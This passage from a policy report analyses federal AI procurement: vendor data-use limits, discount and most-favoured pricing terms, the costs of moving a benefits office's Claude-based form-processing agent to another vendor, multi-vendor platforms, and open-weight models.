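Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticised HHS's sole-source notice, influenced the relevant part of the clause. At a hearing in July, she proposed deciding which records the government should protect by asking whether a record is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this from many records together, even if no single one shows it. Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that the final definition of "government usage context" uses nearly the same criteria.

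Tillipman told Will that protecting sensitive information was in tension with keeping the product useful and vendors willing to supply it. The June draft barred vendors from using government data to guide sales or pricing strategy. If the final clause applies that ban to usage context, a vendor couldn't study an agency's work patterns before renewal talks. But it would still know how many tokens the agency buys, because it needs that number for billing.

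### Price terms

The fixed discounts in both 2026 agreements delay a steep price increase for 27 months, but they don't fix the list price or any later prices. An agency could try to add a maximum price per token to its own order, along with prices for later years that it can accept or decline. Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to agree, and an agency has the most leverage before it builds anything on their models.

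Most-favoured pricing, which OpenAI reportedly accepted, requires a vendor to give the government its best price. This makes it harder to charge locked-in agencies more than other customers, because the vendor can raise the government's price only by raising everyone's. The vendor can get around this by offering another customer, such as a bank, free support instead of a lower price. The term can also discourage discounts to other customers, since the government would have to receive them too.

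An agency with no minimum spend can divide its work between vendors or move one task at a time, but moving the work costs as much as it would with a minimum.

### Moving a document-processing agent

Suppose a benefits office receives 200,000 application forms a year. It has built an agent on Claude that reads each form, extracts 30 facts, checks them against the eligibility rules and enters them in the case system. The office wants to move the agent to another vendor.

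With good export rights, it gets back the forms, the extracted facts, its instructions to the model and its library of eligibility rules. This is valuable, and without it the office might have to start again. But several jobs remain:

- Engineers have to adapt the code that lets the model search the rules and write to the case system, because vendors' APIs differ.
- The instructions may need rewriting, since wording that works well with one model can work badly with another.
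- If the office searches its rules using an index made by the old vendor's software, it may have to rebuild the index.
- Security officials have to approve the new product.
- Staff have to learn where the new model makes mistakes.

The last job is easy to underestimate. If Claude mostly misread handwritten dates, caseworkers will have learned to check dates. A new model might read dates perfectly but confuse gross and net income, and staff could miss those errors even if it made fewer mistakes overall.

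A hypothetical example shows how this can keep an office with its vendor. All the figures are invented except Claude's price. If each form takes 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $9,600 a year with the 40% discount and $16,000 without it. If the discount ends and an equally good rival charges $9,600, switching would save $6,400 a year.

To switch, the office needs 300 hours of engineering at $100 an hour, or $30,000, and a test set of 2,000 forms with verified answers. If a caseworker takes ten minutes per form at $50 an hour, the test set adds about $16,700. The savings would take more than seven years to cover both costs, so it would make sense for the office to stay and pay two-thirds more, even though it could export everything.

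An office that already owned the test set would need just under five years. M-25-22's testing rule could therefore help agencies switch more than its brief mention of portability does, because an agency that tests its current model on its own data can use the same data to judge a replacement.

The size of the office matters even more. An office with 2 million forms would save $64,000 a year for roughly the same one-time work, and would recover the $46,700 cost of that work in about nine months. This makes it easier for large users to leave, though a large department may have dozens of separate tools to move. The small office loses $6,400 a year by staying, a real but small cost of lock-in.

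### Several models through one platform

USAi and the large cloud companies can remove some of this work by offering several models through one service. An agency can then keep its login, security controls and much of its code when it changes models, as the FDA did when it moved its Elsa tool from Claude to Gemini. Agencies can also conveniently run the 2,000 test forms through several products on USAi, which is GSA's platform, though they now pay a fee to use it.

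The office would still have to revise its instructions and retrain staff. It would also depend on the platform's operator, which may later charge more or drop a model, as GSA dropped Claude in February. GSA doesn't control a cloud company's service, but it isn't yet clear whether the AI vendors' discounts apply there, and moving stored data to another cloud can require a separate project.

### Agreements with several suppliers

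An agency can also hold a competition and sign agreements with several vendors, as HHS plans to do. It can then give each new task to the vendor that offers the best combination of price and quality. This protects the agency from a vendor's price increase, a political ban or a decline in quality, as long as more than one vendor gets real work. If every order goes to Claude, the agency can still buy from the other vendors, but it will have no tested replacement and no staff who know the alternatives.

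There is a good argument for standardising on one supplier instead. In the earlier example, an agency with 10,000 employees paid $475,200 a year for Claude chat tokens. Training all of them in a second product for one hour would cost $500,000 at $50 an hour each, which is more than the annual token bill. The agency would also have to approve and support two products. A department that promised all its business to one vendor might also negotiate a bigger discount.

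The argument applies most strongly to giving everyone two products, which few agencies need to do. Training 500 people in the second product would cost $25,000 and keep its security approval and some experience in place. An agency that splits the work also keeps the published OneGov discounts, because they are the same for large and small buyers. Maintaining two complete versions of a custom agent would often be wasteful. A current test set and one successful trial with another vendor would give the agency much of the protection for less money.

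### Open-weight models

Agencies can also use open-weight models as an alternative to their main vendor's. Developers publish the weights of these models, so an agency can download one and run it on its own computers or pay a hosting company to run it. In a July letter, more than 230 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that such models help users avoid being locked in to one provider.

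They do remove some kinds of dependence. Once an agency has a copy and a suitable licence, the developer can't raise the price of running it, shut it down or replace it with a version that behaves differently. If a hosting company raises its price, the agency can move the same model to another host, and the agency's instructions and test results remain useful. In the benefits office's case, that would avoid much of the expensive part of switching.

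In return, the agency must pay for servers and people to run them, whether or not staff use the model. An office with a $9,600 token bill could not justify that expense, so it would need a host or a shared government service. A department with heavy, steady use might save money. Under M-25-22, an official must still authorise the system before anyone uses it. White House officials said in August that they would review only closed models for security risks, so agencies may have less central help in judging open ones.

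Open-weight models are also still some months behind the best closed ones, which matters a great deal for difficult coding but probably little for extracting facts from a form. An agency that wants better open-weight models depends on someone continuing to publish new versions.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and federal agencies may not be able to use them for long, if at all. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They also called for more American open models. Their recommendations are not law, but M-25-22 already favours American AI, and GSA's clause does not exempt open-weight models from its foreign-control requirements.

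The chairs also warned that removing Chinese models later would take years. If so, users can become dependent even on a free model. An agency that wants an open-weight fallback would be safer choosing an American one, even if it is somewhat lower in quality, and testing it on routine work first.
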